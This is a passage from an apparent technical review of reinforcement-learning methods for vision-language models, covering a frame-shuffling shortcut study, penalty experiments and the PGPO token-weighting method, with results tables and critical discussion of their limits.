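At the start, 75% to 78% of the answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, far above the 20% expected if the model guessed at random on the shuffled frames. The rate rose to about 91% between about steps 16 and 24, then levelled off. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for answers that were correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The table gives averages after each run had levelled off. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

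| Penalty strength | Same answer after shuffling (%) | Correct on the original (%) | Correct and the same (%) | Correct but different after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

The penalty made the model more sensitive to the order of frames, but accuracy fell sharply. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. Another possible explanation is the reward, which gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. With the penalty at strength 1, a correct answer earns nothing if the model also gives it when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the training favoured some wrong answers over some correct ones.

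A model that views the frames carefully can also give the same answer after they are shuffled. If they show a glass at different stages of being filled, the model can work out their original order. Shuffling also leaves all the objects and people visible, so the test measures whether the answer depends on the order of the frames, not whether the model attends to their content. Repeating the test with blank frames would show whether the model had stopped using the video altogether.

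The shortcut was at least partly reversible. With the penalty at strength 1, the rate of unchanged answers rose to about 89% and later fell to 67%. At strength 2, the penalty suppressed the shortcut earlier, but the rate fluctuated more.

Xu also resumed the training run that had no penalty from different points, each time adding a penalty of strength 1 and training for another 50 steps. The rate fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, and to between 74% and 78% when it began during the rise. When it began afterwards, the rate stayed between 78% and 88%. This suggests adding the penalty early works better, although 50 steps may be too few to reverse an established shortcut.

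The timing results are also hard to reconcile with the longer run at strength 1, where the shortcut formed even though the penalty was applied from the start. Only the runs without a penalty had a second seed, so chance may explain some of these differences. Xu describes the work as a case study of one model and acknowledges that the exact timing may not hold for others.

### Which tokens depend on the picture

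PAPO applies its extra term to the whole answer, but most of an answer may have little to do with the picture. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measured the *visual dependence* of each token. If $s_t$ is the question together with the answer so far, the dependence at step $t$ is

$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

which compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without the picture.

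Dependence was low for most tokens and high for a small minority. Numbers and geometric terms scored higher than words that carry little content. When the model described photographs, the names of objects that were there scored higher on average than the names of objects that weren't. This suggests that the model named the absent objects mostly because of language patterns it had learned.

Their method, PGPO, gives more of the credit or blame for an answer to the tokens that depend on the picture. It compresses the dependence scores and rescales them within each answer to a score $I_t$ between 0 and 1. A token then receives the weight

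$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} I_t/0.4 & \text{if } I_t < 0.4,\\ 1 + 2\,(I_t - 0.4)/0.6 & \text{if } I_t \ge 0.4.\end{cases}$$

Finally, the method rescales the weights to average 1. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, where eight score 0.1, one scores 0.4 and one scores 1. Their final weights are about 0.42, 1.67 and 5. The most dependent token, perhaps a length read from a diagram, therefore has twelve times as much influence on training as each of the eight low-scoring tokens.

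The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks and a picture-heavy part of one of them. VPPO is an earlier method that trains only on tokens with high visual dependence.

| Training | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 50.9 |
| DAPO | 43.8 | 52.7 |
| PAPO | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| VPPO | 45.3 | 54.1 |
| PGPO | 46.0 | 54.7 |

Ye and colleagues report an average gain of 18.7 points over the untrained models, but GRPO alone provides most of it. PGPO scores about 2 points higher than DAPO and 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than VPPO. The weights added about 10% to the training time. Giving DAPO the same extra time raised its score by only 0.1 points.

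The table also gives a fairer estimate of PAPO's benefit. Ye and colleagues scored the larger DAPO model before it collapsed, and PAPO's lead over it was 0.9 points, compared with about 8 in the original paper. The two papers used somewhat different benchmarks, but the collapse probably accounts for most of the gap between the two leads.

PGPO rescales tokens' dependence on the picture within each answer, so one token still gets the maximum score of 1 even if the model guesses the answer from the question's wording. The score also doesn't distinguish the influence of the relevant object from that of a misleading detail. If the model uses a misleading detail to reach a correct answer, PGPO would therefore reinforce the tokens that relied on it, much as TLDA protects whichever pixels the current policy already uses.

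The average visual dependence of the tokens rose during training, though under DAPO it levelled off towards the end. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model rely less on visual input. This need not contradict Xu's result, because Ye and colleagues removed the whole picture while Xu changed only the order of the frames. A model could come to depend more on the content of the frames while depending less on their order.

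### Accuracy and the representation

Liu and colleagues froze the vision encoder in their experiments, as did Xu, so training could change how the language layers used the encoder's features but not the features themselves. NoisyRollout's higher score on HallusionBench, which tests perception, therefore can't come from a better encoder. The representations formed in the language layers may still have changed.

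There is little direct evidence about vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning. Xu compared the language layers of models trained with different penalties and found that the middle layers differed most, but the differences were small enough to be sampling noise. Wang and colleagues show attention maps in which PAPO directs more attention to the picture and to prominent objects. These maps are selected examples and have the same limits as saliency maps.

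Benchmark accuracy doesn't show why a model gets a question about a chart wrong. The language layers may never have encoded the plotted value, or they may have encoded it but the wording of the question overrode it. A probe trained to read the value from those layers could help tell which happened.
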